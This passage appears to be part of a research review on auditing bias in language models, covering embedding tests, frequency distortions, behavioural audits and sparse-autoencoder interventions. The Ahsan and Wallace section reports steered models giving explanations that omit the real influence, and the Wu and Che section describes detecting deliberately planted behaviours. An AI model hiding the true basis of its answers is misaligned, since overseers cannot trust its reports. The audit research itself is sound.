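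Another successor, the LLM Word Association Test, doesn't use vectors and works on closed models. A model pairs each word in a mixed list with one of two names, such as Ben or Julia. If it gives Ben 80 per cent of the career words and Julia 70 per cent of the family words, the score is 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this test and finds that reasoning before answering reduces some of the biases. Reasoning doesn't change what the model was trained on, so the score can't be a direct measure of the training data.

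### Tracing a score to documents

Embedding-association tests have support that feature inventories lack, because researchers have changed the training text and measured the effect on the score. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues, 2018) defines a document's contribution as the score with the document in the corpus minus the score without it.

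Retraining an embedding for each document would take far too long, so the method approximates the result. GloVe learns from a table of how often each pair of words occurs close together, and removing a document subtracts its counts from the table. The method then estimates how each affected word vector would move, while holding the other parameters fixed. Only the vectors for words in the test matter, so it is feasible to score every document in a large corpus.

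Brunet and colleagues checked the estimates by removing sets of documents from Simple English Wikipedia and from 20 years of *New York Times* articles, then retraining the embeddings. The estimated and actual changes agreed closely (r² of at least 0.985). Of 40 sets chosen to change the score, 38 did so significantly, compared with 2 of 36 random sets.

Most of the influential articles had effects that made sense. Obituaries of male scientists strengthened the association between men and science, while an article about the glass ceiling for women in astronomy weakened it. Some influential articles contained none of the test's science or arts words, only synonyms, so a count of how often "she" occurs near "physics" would miss them.

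The experiment also shows that the score can be fragile, since removing 0.07 per cent of the *New York Times* articles was enough to reverse its sign. Two almost identical newspaper archives could therefore seem to contain opposite stereotypes. Rare words in the lists, such as "hers" and "astronomy", contributed much to this fragility because a few documents can change their vectors substantially. An auditor who tested the names of small countries would face the same problem.

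### Scores that follow word counts

Frequency can affect these scores even when the text contains no associations. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, calculated s for about 222,000 words in English Wikipedia, with female words as A and male words as B. Common words tended to score as male. To test whether this was a real property of Wikipedia, they shuffled all of its words at random and trained new embeddings. Shuffling destroys every association but leaves each word's frequency unchanged. Common words still scored as male, with large effect sizes for words that occurred more than about 10,000 times.

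Valentini and colleagues suggest that the scores reflect the difference in frequency between the gendered words themselves, since "he" occurs 11.8 million times in their corpus and "she" 3.5 million. In a companion experiment that supports this, *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) deleted random sentences containing "he" until it occurred only a million, 100,000 or 10,000 times. In GloVe embeddings, "war" and "battle" scored as more female than "hostess" once "he" was rare enough. Changing the frequency of "european" or "poor" shifted scores for ethnicity and affluence in much the same way.

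This is a serious problem for a bias audit because count skew can look like association skew. If a corpus mentions Malawi far less than France, the two names could get different scores for poverty even if it describes both countries the same way.

A score based on counts avoids most of the problem:

log [P(x | A) / P(x | B)]

Here P(x | A) is the share of the words near A that are x. If "war" makes up 2 in 10,000 of the words near "he" and 1 in 10,000 of those near "she", the ratio is 2, however often each pronoun occurs. In the shuffled text, this score did not clearly depend on frequency, though it skewed slightly male throughout. It is noisy for rare words, ignores synonyms, and requires the corpus.

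### Country names in BERT

*Richer Countries and Richer Representations* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) provides the closest evidence on frequency and geographic bias. It studies BERT, using Wikipedia and a collection of books to estimate how often the model's training text mentioned each country. BERT has whole tokens for common words and splits others into pieces, so "Andorra" becomes "And" and "orra".

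| Pieces in the name | Countries | Average mentions | Average GDP (billion dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 134 | 74,882 | 431 |
| 2 | 32 | 68,148 | 871 |
| 3 | 15 | 8,711 | 35 |
| 4 or more | 12 | 4,309 | 15 |

The second row includes the United States, which has a two-word name and accounts for most of that row's average GDP. Across countries, the number of mentions and GDP had a correlation of 0.82, so BERT tends to break up the names of poorer countries.

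Rarely mentioned countries were also less distinct from each other. Among countries with a token of their own, the least frequent tenth had an average cosine similarity of 0.610, compared with 0.582 for the most frequent tenth. This effect is real but small. Frequency explained only 8 per cent of the variation in how similar a country was to all the others, so an auditor could not infer a country's frequency from its distinctness.

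The difference in prediction was larger. Zhou and colleagues hid country names in Wikipedia sentences and asked BERT to fill them in. BERT was right 42 per cent of the time for high-frequency countries and 26 per cent for low-frequency ones. Part of this gap may arise because BERT tends to predict common names when its confidence is low. The ten countries it predicted most often made up 25 per cent of its predictions, although each country was the right answer equally often.

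The researchers then trained BERT further on 1,000 sentences about each of 20 countries. Its accuracy rose by 13 per cent for those countries and fell by 3 per cent for the others. This is good evidence that exposure to text affects prediction, but it doesn't show whether BERT learned more about the 20 countries or just became more likely to guess them.

An earlier paper, *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021), explains how frequency could affect similarity. In BERT, a word has a separate vector for each sentence it appears in. The researchers measured the smallest ball that would contain ten of a word's vectors and found larger balls for more frequent words (a correlation of 0.63). The average radius for the names of African countries was 85 per cent of that for North American ones. It was still only 87 per cent when the researchers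 put every name into the same sentences, so the variety of the test sentences can't explain the difference.

Compared with human ratings, cosine similarity tended to be too low for words with large balls and too high for words with small ones. The distortion is reversed in the older embeddings, where frequent words tend to be more similar to each other than other words are. An auditor therefore can't apply one type of model's frequency correction to another.

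### Newer models

Studies from 2026 suggest that frequency and country still matter in newer models, though none repeats the BERT measurements. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested whether models still give a memorised capital city when the prompt contradicts it. If frequent exposure makes facts harder to override, models should do this more often for frequently mentioned countries. Of the 31 models tested, 17 clearly did, including most of the older Pythia family and most variants of Ministral, a newer one. The frequencies came from a general word list rather than each model's training data, which may have weakened the pattern. Differences in wording changed the rate of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points.

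*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3.5 27B with questions about social norms in 75 countries. It compared each model's internal state just before it answered, with and without the country's name in the prompt. Naming the United States changed the internal state least in all three models, and naming other English-speaking countries also changed it less than naming most countries did. When the prompt named no country, the models' answers matched the norms of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of the other countries. Naming the country reduced the gap to 7 to 9 points.

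One would expect these results from training text dominated by American English, but Arif and colleagues didn't count any training text. The questions were in English, and later training on how to answer users may also have favoured American norms.

Even where text shapes a model's geometry, a particular gap in the text may not show in that geometry. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains why models arrange the months in a circle. How often two months occur together depends on the time between them, and the circle follows mathematically from that pattern. The circle remained in the researchers' word embeddings even after they deleted every sentence that mentioned two months together, because other words also vary with the seasons. Likewise, "Kenya" and "Uganda" could have similar vectors in a model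 whose training text never mentioned them together.

### BiasLens

BiasLens brings sparse autoencoders into an association test. Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*, designed it to score a model's bias without a hand-made collection of test questions. To find out whether a model links "doctor" more closely with one gender, it works as follows:

1. Have GPT-4o write sentences about doctors, and collect random web sentences for comparison.
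2. At each layer of the audited model, train a classifier to tell the two sets apart. Its weights give a direction for "doctor".
3. Run a neutral prompt, such as "This is a description of the person", and push the activations along that direction until the classifier is 99.9 per cent confident that they represent "doctor".
4. Pass the final layer's activations from before and after the push through a sparse autoencoder, normalise both lists of feature activations, and subtract the first from the second.
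5. Repeat for "male" and "female", and compare the resulting vectors.

If C is the vector for each concept, the score is

S = |cos(C_doctor, C_male) − cos(C_doctor, C_female)|.

This is the absolute value of WEAT's s with one item in each attribute set. The absolute value removes the direction of the bias, so a score of 0.1 could mean that the model associates doctors with men or with women.

Gao and colleagues compared BiasLens with six other measures on three models. The first four rows of the table come from classifying the sentiment of reviews, and the last two from sentences about gender and occupation. Each value is a rank correlation.

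| Measure | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in classification quality (F1) | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.14 | 0.89 | −0.94 |
| Individual fairness | 0.43 | 0.77 | −0.71 |
| Group fairness | 0.26 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| SEAT | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| Perplexity | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.15 |

The abstract reports strong agreement, with correlations above 0.85, but only four of the 18 correlations are that high. The review measures ranked only six concepts, such as food and service, so a correlation of 0.94 means the two rankings differ by one swap of neighbours, and −0.94 means one is almost the reverse of the other. Some of the conflict on Llama arises because the behavioural measures disagree with each other there. The results for Gemma 2 9B are promising, but the method needs testing on many more concepts.

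Gao and colleagues also looked for bias in medical concepts in Gemma 2 2B. The score for "surgery" with public and private insurance was 0.113, and the score for "pain" with white and black was 0.001. They read the first score as a sign that the model links surgery with insured patients. But patients with public insurance are insured too, and the score doesn't show which type of insurance the model links with surgery. They also give no significance test for these scores, so it's unclear whether 0.113 is large.

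The sentences from GPT-4o are a further concern for a data audit. If most of the doctors in them were men, the "doctor" direction could lean towards "male" in any model. An auditor could check this by swapping the pronouns in those sentences and repeating the test. Even a sound score would describe only the model, because the study did not compare its results with training data.

### Significance and surprise

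WEAT's clearest advantage over a feature inventory is its permutation test. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) explains that an effect size alone could be an artefact of how the vectors are spread out, which the test is meant to rule out. The test doesn't rule out an effect of word frequency, however. If all the words in X are common and all those in Y are rare, the actual split into X and Y could produce a larger difference than nearly all random splits of the same words from frequency alone. The p-value would then be small even for vectors trained on shuffled text. Matching the two sets on frequency would help, as would retraining on shuffled text if the auditor has the corpus.

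*A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) advises treating WEAT results with caution, citing a proof that the test systematically overestimates bias.

Feature inventories have no agreed null distribution, and neither do measures built on features, such as the overlap index for religion and violence. Standard quality scores can't substitute for one. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed parts of their dictionaries at random values, the dictionaries scored about as well as fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 for detecting concepts from a few features, compared with 0.72 after full training, and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.72.

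An auditor could build a null distribution from enough of the random networks that Heap and colleagues recommend as a control. The auditor could train a dictionary on each of 19 copies of the model with different random weights, and count the American and African city features in each. If the real model's gap were larger than all 19 of the random copies' gaps, the p-value would be 1 in 20. This would show that training had affected the gap, but not that the training data had too little about Africa.

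An inventory is better than WEAT at finding biases nobody thought to look for. For example, no auditor would have listed the phrase "I hope it is correct" in Tulu-3's fine-tuning data as a suspected bias. The automatic version of WEAT narrows this advantage, but it can only find associations between words in its vocabulary, while a feature can represent a tone or a type of argument. Searching widely produces false discoveries with both methods. An auditor who tests 200 unbiased associations at the 5 per cent level should expect about ten to look significant.

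### Gradual distortion and missing features

A country whose name is rare in the training data still has a vector in an embedding, even if that vector is noisy or too close to its neighbours. The country may have no sparse feature if its name falls below the dictionary's frequency cutoff. Sparse features could therefore remove the frequency distortion for some countries and make it worse for others.

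Suppose a model represents each African country as the sum of a shared vector of length 1 and a vector specific to that country, with all these vectors at right angles to each other. If two countries' specific vectors both have length a, the cosine between the countries is 1 / (1 + a²). For two frequently mentioned countries with a = 1, this is 0.5. For two less frequently mentioned ones with a = 0.6, it is about 0.74, so the rarer pair looks more alike.

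Now suppose an auditor uses a dictionary and records only which features are active. If each rarer country has its own feature, it activates that feature and one shared feature, just as the common countries do. The cosine is then 0.5 for both pairs, and the distortion is gone. If neither rarer country has its own feature, both activate only the shared one, so their cosine is 1 and the auditor can't tell them apart.

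In real dictionaries, frequency also affects what kind of feature a word gets. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) examined features in GPT-2 that respond to only one token. About two-thirds were for tokens ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 by frequency. Rarer tokens accounted for 28 per cent of the single-token features, but 53 per cent of the features that respond to several unrelated things. A name that is split into several tokens can't have a single-token feature, so the uneven splitting of country names could carry over into an inventory.

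Comparing whole patterns of features, as BiasLens does, may reduce the effect of a missing feature. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, groups of features matched the labelled attributes of birds better than single features did. A country without its own feature might still differ from its neighbours in the features it activates for languages, rivers or religions.

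Researchers could measure the effect in OLMo, whose training text is public. They would put about 190 country names into identical sentences and calculate how similar each pair of names is, first from the model's activations and then from the features of several dictionaries. They could then check how much of the variation in each set of similarities is explained by how often the names appear in the training text. If features reduce the distortion, these counts should explain less of the variation with features than with activations for countries above the frequency cutoff. If the rarest countries also become almost indistinguishable, the dictionary has replaced a gradual distortion with a sharp one.

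## Behavioural bias audits and interventions on demographic features

A behavioural bias audit needs only a model's answers, not the internal vectors that embedding-association tests require, so anyone who can use a closed model can run one. The audit usually compares two prompts that differ in one cue. This design comes from labour economics, where researchers sent employers identical résumés under different names. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), the résumés with White-sounding names received more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

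### Changing one cue

If f is the score that a model gives an application, the audit calculates

effect = mean of [f(application with name A) − f(application with name B)]

over many applications. Everything else in each pair is identical, so a consistent difference must come from the name. It may still not come from the group that the auditor had in mind, because a name can also suggest age, class or religion.

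*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* describes two results that make such audits hard to interpret. Tonneau and colleagues used 14.8 million prompts to compare different cues for the same group. The cues' effects on the models' responses only partly overlapped, and the size and direction of the apparent bias depended on the cue. Vohra and Ravikiran swapped names in applications for jobs and loans and in medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after they corrected for multiple testing. The choice between rating and ranking the applications mattered about as much as the demographic cue, possibly because two equally good applicants can get the same rating, but a ranking forces the model to put one of them first.

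A null result for names doesn't show that the training text treated the groups alike. Later training may have suppressed the difference, or the name may have been too weak a cue. The same paper cites evidence that nine open-weight models could infer demographic identity from the prose of résumés without names. If the prose already suggests one group, a name that suggests another gives the model contradictory cues. It also cites racist decisions based on dialect alone, which an audit of names would miss.

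In some languages, it is difficult to change a pronoun's gender without changing other words. In Spanish, a sentence that begins "Ella es" ("She is") requires a feminine noun, so a model that completes it with "ingeniera" may only be following the grammar. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) therefore leaves both the pronoun and the occupation blank and has the model choose between two grammatical pairs, "él/ingeniero" and "ella/ingeniera".

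The number of replies per prompt also matters. At a temperature of zero, a setting that removes the randomness from a model's choice of words, the auditor sees only the most likely answer. If a cue raised the probability of "no" from 10 to 40 per cent, the answer would still be "yes" with or without the cue. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) took one reply per prompt at a low temperature, which has nearly the same limitation. *From Language to Country to Valence* collected ten valid answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.7, which can reveal such a shift. However, its scores exclude refusals, so they could miss a model's tendency to refuse questions about one group more often.

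### Countries and languages

An auditor can change a geographic cue by naming a country or by switching to its language. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) separates the two in an 840-call audit of individualist and collectivist values in Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two of its four conditions add a sentence such as "I am from India" to the prompt, once in English and once in the country's language. If the answers are the same in both, the model is responding to the stated nationality rather than the language.

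The language of a prompt affects what an auditor can infer about training data. A Hindi prompt may draw more on text by Hindi speakers, while an English prompt that mentions India may draw on descriptions of Indians in English text. An auditor who used only the English prompt could mistake a foreign stereotype of India for knowledge of the country.

Naming a country can also show that a model has learned more than its default answers suggest. In Arif and colleagues' study of social norms, naming the country closed most of the gap between English-speaking countries and the others, so an auditor who looked only at the default answers would have underestimated what the models had learned about those other countries.

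Stereotypes also vary with the language of the prompt. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), at the testing company Giskard, had 247 people judge which associations in models' outputs were harmful. Every model produced harmful associations, which tended to concern locally prominent groups. These associations were usually specific to one language or shared within a cultural region, so an audit conducted only in English would miss many of them.

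One would expect this if the text in each language contributed its own associations. Another explanation is that developers train models to avoid the stereotypes that English speakers notice and pay less attention to others. *Same question, different history* (2026) cites work in which models used Western reference points even when people addressed them in other languages. The same model could assume a Western holiday in an Arabic conversation and also repeat a local stereotype about a neighbouring country.

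### OLMo's outputs and its training text

Researchers can measure how much a model's outputs reveal about its training data only if they can count that data. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2026) compared the outputs of OLMo 7B with its training corpus, Dolma. For each of 220 occupations, they retrieved 100,000 Dolma documents using the search tools of Elazar and colleagues, then counted male and female words, such as "he" and "daughter", in the sentences that mentioned the occupation. Only 28 of the occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8 per cent.

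These counts are a reasonable but imperfect ground truth. For example, "She thanked the surgeon" counts as a female mention of surgeons even though the surgeon may be a man.

Thaler and colleagues next compared three versions of the model. The base model had learned only to continue text. OLMo 7B SFT had also trained on example answers to instructions, and OLMo 7B Instruct had trained further on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The researchers wrote 23 prompts per occupation (13 neutral, five flattering and five critical) and generated 50 responses to each under four sampling settings, more than 3 million in total. They counted a response only if all its gendered words were of the same gender.

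The table shows how far women's share of the responses was above or below their share in Dolma, in percentage points.

| Sector | Base | SFT | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and engineering | −7.1 | +20.7 | +50.9 |
| Life and social science | −5.4 | +31.6 | +51.8 |
| Cleaning | +2.7 | +11.2 | +29.3 |
| Construction and extraction | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |
| Installation and repair | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |
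| Average over all sectors | −8.5 | +10.5 | +27.1 |

The base model followed the data closely but exaggerated the male majority somewhat, while Instruct reversed it in most occupations. The paper's scores for architecture and engineering imply that women made up about 19 per cent of the gendered mentions in Dolma, 12 per cent in the base model's responses and 70 per cent in Instruct's. Both models were pretrained on the same corpus, so an auditor who had only Instruct's answers would have inferred that the corpus mostly portrayed engineers as women.

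*How Far Can Bias Go?* claims in its abstract that the outputs amplify the biases in the data, whatever the settings or prompts, but its figures support this only for the base model. The paper calls that model's amplification slight in the introduction and significant in the results. Its formula also treats any increase in women's share as amplification, so the base model counts as reducing the bias even though it makes the shortage of women worse.

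Thaler and colleagues also scored each source by its distance from an equal split between men and women. This score hides the reversal because it ignores direction. Dolma and Instruct both averaged 0.25, although Dolma leaned towards men and Instruct mostly towards women.

The fine-tuning data don't explain the reversal in any simple way. In the SFT examples, 61 per cent of the gendered associations were male. Installation and repair was an exception, with 52 per cent female, yet SFT's responses in that sector included fewer women than Dolma did. The answers in Instruct's preference training data also leaned male, by 12.8 per cent in the preferred set and 20.4 per cent in the rejected one. Preference training teaches a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones, so the difference between the sets may have pushed Instruct towards women even though both leaned male. If so, the outputs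 reflect that difference and can't show what most of the data contained.

Part of the reversal could also come from the prompts. The base model continued sentence openings such as "The plumber works", while the other two models answered requests, such as a request for a plumber's profile. Thaler and colleagues used sentence openings because the base model needed incomplete sentences to produce coherent text. Within each model, the type of prompt and the sampling settings explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in women's share, but no model received both sentence openings and requests. Giving the sentence openings to Instruct would show how much the prompt style mattered.

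A base model's outputs, then, can be a good guide to the direction of a skew in the data. The outputs of fine-tuned models, which most people use, can indicate the wrong direction.

### Adding biased text on purpose

Even if an auditor gets the direction of a bias right, its size in the outputs may not show how much biased text the model was trained on. Kabir, Tahsin and Ananiadou (2025), in *From n-gram to Attention*, examined this by adding controlled amounts of bias to language models' training data. They compared transformers, the type of model behind current chatbots, with n-gram models, which predict the next word from counts of short word sequences.

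N-gram models and transformers responded differently to the added bias. In n-gram models, the spread of bias depended strongly on how many preceding words the model used, while transformers were less sensitive to their design. Some biases, including bias about sexual orientation, grew disproportionately. The period the text came from also affected the results.

To estimate the bias in training data from a model's outputs, an auditor would therefore need a separate conversion for each architecture and each type of bias. If a model showed twice as much bias about sexual orientation as about religion, its training text might still have contained equal amounts of each bias. However, the experiment measured bias in language modelling, not in features.

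### Ablation and steering

A feature inventory might help where a model's outputs are misleading, because it describes what happens inside the model before it answers. Using an inventory as evidence about training data requires three separate claims: the model has a feature for the group, the feature changes the model's behaviour, and the feature reflects a skew in the training text. Researchers can test the second claim by changing the feature while the model runs.

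The approach is older than sparse autoencoders. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) began with a paired prompt, "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compared two continuations:

y = P("was screaming") / P("was caring")

A model that associates nurses with women will tend to treat "she" as referring to the nurse, which makes "was caring" more likely and y small. Replacing "she" with "he" should raise y, say from 0.2 to 1.5. The researchers then kept "she" in the text but gave one attention head, a component that controls which earlier words the model draws on, the settings it would have had with "he". If this change alone raised y to 0.5, that head would account for part of the effect.

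With a sparse autoencoder, researchers can intervene on a feature. If h is the model's activation, zⱼ the strength of feature j and dⱼ its direction, the two main interventions are

ablation: h ← h − zⱼ dⱼ

steering: h ← h + γ dⱼ

Ablation removes the feature's contribution, while steering adds more of its direction, scaled by γ. The two can give different results. If a model represents a patient's race in ten features, ablating one may change nothing because the other nine remain, but steering it strongly could still change the answer. A large steering effect shows that the direction can influence the model, but not that the model normally relies on it.

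### A race feature in hospital notes

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, tested both interventions on a demographic feature. They used the instruction-tuned 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, with Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 16,000 units. They ran hospital discharge summaries through the models, recorded each feature's highest activation in each note, and trained a classifier to predict from these values whether the patient was Black or white. Only 4.3 per cent of the notes mentioned race.

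In both models, the most predictive feature responded to references to African Americans. When one note from a Black patient and one from a white patient were picked at random, the feature was more active on the Black patient's note 63 per cent of the time in the smaller model and 72 per cent in the larger, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The feature also fired on mentions of conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as gestational hypertension, and on mentions of cocaine, incarceration, gunshot wounds and altercations with the police.

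The researchers had to relabel the features using hospital text. One feature, which Neuronpedia had labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", fired on heart valve replacements in the notes. An auditor who searched the original labels for medical features would have missed it.

This is good evidence that the models have a feature linking Black people with drugs and crime. But the hospital's notes may have influenced which feature the researchers found. If notes about Black patients at this hospital mentioned cocaine more often, a feature that fired on both subjects would predict race better than one that fired only on "African American". The classifier would then have favoured the mixed feature, even if the dictionary also had a cleaner one.

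For the steering test, Ahsan and Wallace gave the models 500 short accounts of hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. Strengthening the feature raised the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening a feature for white people changed the share by −1 point in the smaller model and +9 in the larger.

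The effect is striking, but its size is hard to interpret. The researchers chose the steering strength by looking for a high share of "yes" answers without much loss of fluency, so they partly selected for a large effect. The steering direction may also itself encode an association with violence. Adding something like "gunshot wound" to a patient's representation could raise the predicted likelihood of belligerence without any inference from race. Steering with a feature that responds to violence but not to race would help separate these explanations.

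The models' written explanations did not reveal the influence. The prompt required each answer to begin by stating the patient's race, which the models usually gave as Black after steering, but none of the explanations that followed mentioned race as a reason. One instead cited the patient's stress, anxiety and medication. An auditor who trusted the explanations would have missed an influence that the researchers had created. However, the prompt asked for the answer before the reasoning, so the explanations were justifications of an answer already given. Reasoning written before the answer might be more revealing.

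### Removing the race feature

Ablation worked well on a simple task. Ahsan and Wallace asked the models to invent patients with a given condition, 500 times per condition, and measured how many were Black. They compared ablation with an added instruction to avoid demographics that only reflect stereotypes.

| Condition | Model | No intervention | Instruction | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
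| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

The more realistic tasks used paired prompts. The researchers inserted either "African-American" or "white" into the same hospital note and asked whether the patient was at risk of one of these conditions. In a separate set of 100 cases, in all of which the patient should receive pain medication, they asked whether to give it. For each version they measured how strongly the model preferred "yes" to "no":

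preference = logit("yes") − logit("no")

A logit is the score a model gives a possible next word, and the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the words' probabilities. For uterine fibroids in the larger model, the preference for "yes" was 0.51 higher in the version with a Black patient, which multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 1.7. The gap was statistically significant in all five tests. In the pain cases, the smaller model favoured Black patients and the larger one favoured white patients, so models of the same family can have opposite biases.

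The researchers then ablated every race-related feature, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger. This had no effect on the gap in three of the five tests. It reduced the gap by 0.05 for fibroids, from 0.51 to about 0.46, and by 0.03 for gestational hypertension. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the tests but overcorrected in the cocaine abuse test. Ablating race features in five layers at once was no better than ablating them in one.

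These models had race features and treated Black and white patients differently, but the features explained little of the difference. An auditor who found the features and the difference could easily assume that the features caused it. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is more dispersed in realistic tasks and more entangled with medical concepts. Absorption, in which a specific feature takes over cases from a general one, could also contribute, as could information that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

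### One dictionary for several models

Comparing demographic features across models is difficult when each model has its own dictionary. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, propose a dictionary that several models share. They train it on the activations of four models reading the same text and label its 65,536 features once. To add a new model, they keep the features fixed and fit only a new decoder. A second, smaller dictionary covers what the shared one fails to reconstruct in the new model.

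An auditor could run paired prompts through this system, find features associated with the difference in outputs, and ablate them. If the difference shrank and unrelated answers stayed the same, the features would be a plausible cause. Wu and Che describe this use, but their experiments concern planted behaviours and political framing, not demographic groups.

In the first experiment, small add-ons made Mistral and Qwen promote a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse, defend Ptolemaic astronomy or advocate for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The feature for the planted behaviour ranked first in the second dictionary in all six runs. On Mistral, the best relevant feature ranked 12th on average with an ordinary sparse autoencoder and 9th with a dictionary shared by two models. Suppressing the top six features during generation reduced the behaviour from 100 per cent of answers to none, though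 some answers became generic.

This is closer to evidence about training than the hospital study, because the researchers knew what they had added to each model. But the second dictionary was trained on transcripts in which the models promoted the dessert. A dictionary trained on many mentions of "Lunaria Mousse" might well have a feature for it regardless of what the model had learned. Running the same transcripts through the original Mistral would test this. The ordinary autoencoder was also trained on much more text, 400 million tokens, so its lower rank may be partly due to the difference in training text.

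The second experiment examined political answers from Qwen 2.5. The researchers found features that the shared dictionary did not cover, for emergency powers, media suspension and law-and-order arguments. Suppressing them lowered the refusal rate on one set of political prompts from 100 to 64 per cent, and the share of law-and-order framing on another from 100 to 42 per cent. Answers about mathematics, code, recipes and weather were essentially unchanged. These controls show that the intervention did not damage the model generally, but none of them was political, so it may also have affected other kinds of political framing.

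Wu and Che describe this as a difference from the four other models, not as a property of Qwen alone. The same limit would apply to a demographic audit. If every model in the reference group had learned from web text with little coverage of Africa, a new model with the same gap would look normal. The shared dictionary also left 73 per cent of the variation in Qwen's activations unexplained when Qwen was outside the reference group, so a missing demographic feature could reflect the dictionary's poor fit.

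### Gender in image search

Interventions on features can also make a bias worse. In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) tried to remove gender from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They searched photographs of celebrities and used KL divergence, which is 0 when two mixes are the same, to compare the gender mix of the results with that of the whole collection.

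| Method | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.114 |
| Setting gender features to zero | 0.260 |
| Select-and-Project | 0.079 |
| Projection of the text prompt, without a sparse autoencoder | 0.071 |

The standard approach, zeroing the features that best predicted gender, more than doubled the average imbalance, though its results varied widely between runs. The researchers' alternative, Select-and-Project, finds the features whose values differ most between photographs of men and women, combines their encoder weights into one gender direction, and removes that direction from the image's vector. The researchers calculate that this is 3.2 times better than the standard approach, but it is only about 1.4 times better than doing nothing.

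Choosing features in this second way also improved the zeroing method, which then reached 0.061. But zeroing lowered CLIP's score for classifying hair colour in the worst-served group from 0.75 to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, while Select-and-Project preserved it. The features therefore contained useful information about gender, but removing them one by one also removed other information.

These results support the claim that gender features can change a model's behaviour. They don't show that an inventory found the bias, because Select-and-Project uses photographs already labelled by gender to choose the features. The researchers also didn't measure how CLIP's training images portrayed men and women.

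### From a causal feature to a skew in the data

A feature can change outputs without reflecting the skew that an auditor would infer from it. Suppose OLMo 7B Instruct had a feature for women that was active on "engineer", and ablating it made the model describe fewer engineers as women. An auditor might conclude that the training text over-represented women in engineering, even though men account for about four-fifths of the gendered mentions in that sector in Dolma.

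The feature that Ahsan and Wallace found is more likely to reflect pretraining text than instruction-tuning data, because Google trained the dictionaries on the base versions of Gemma 2. Google hasn't published the pretraining text, and news reports, medical records and novels could each have linked Black people with cocaine. The feature can't show which source was responsible, or whether the link was stronger in the text than in a stated reference, such as rates of drug use.

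Features might still reveal more about pretraining data than a tuned model's answers do. Instruction tuning could change which gender a model writes about while leaving much of its internal association between occupations and gender intact. Researchers could test this directly on OLMo by training a dictionary on the base model and putting the 220 occupations into identical neutral sentences. They could then measure how strongly male and female features activate in the base model and in the Instruct model, and compare the activations with the counts from Dolma.

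In the study by Thaler and colleagues, the gender balance of the base model's outputs correlated strongly with Dolma's, but the correlation was only moderate to low for the tuned models. If the features in Instruct still matched Dolma's gender balance closely, they would reveal a skew that the model's answers don't show. If they matched it no better than the answers did, a behavioural audit would give the same information with far less work. The test should also include an ordinary classifier trained on the full activations, since gender may be spread over many features, as race seems to be in the hospital notes.
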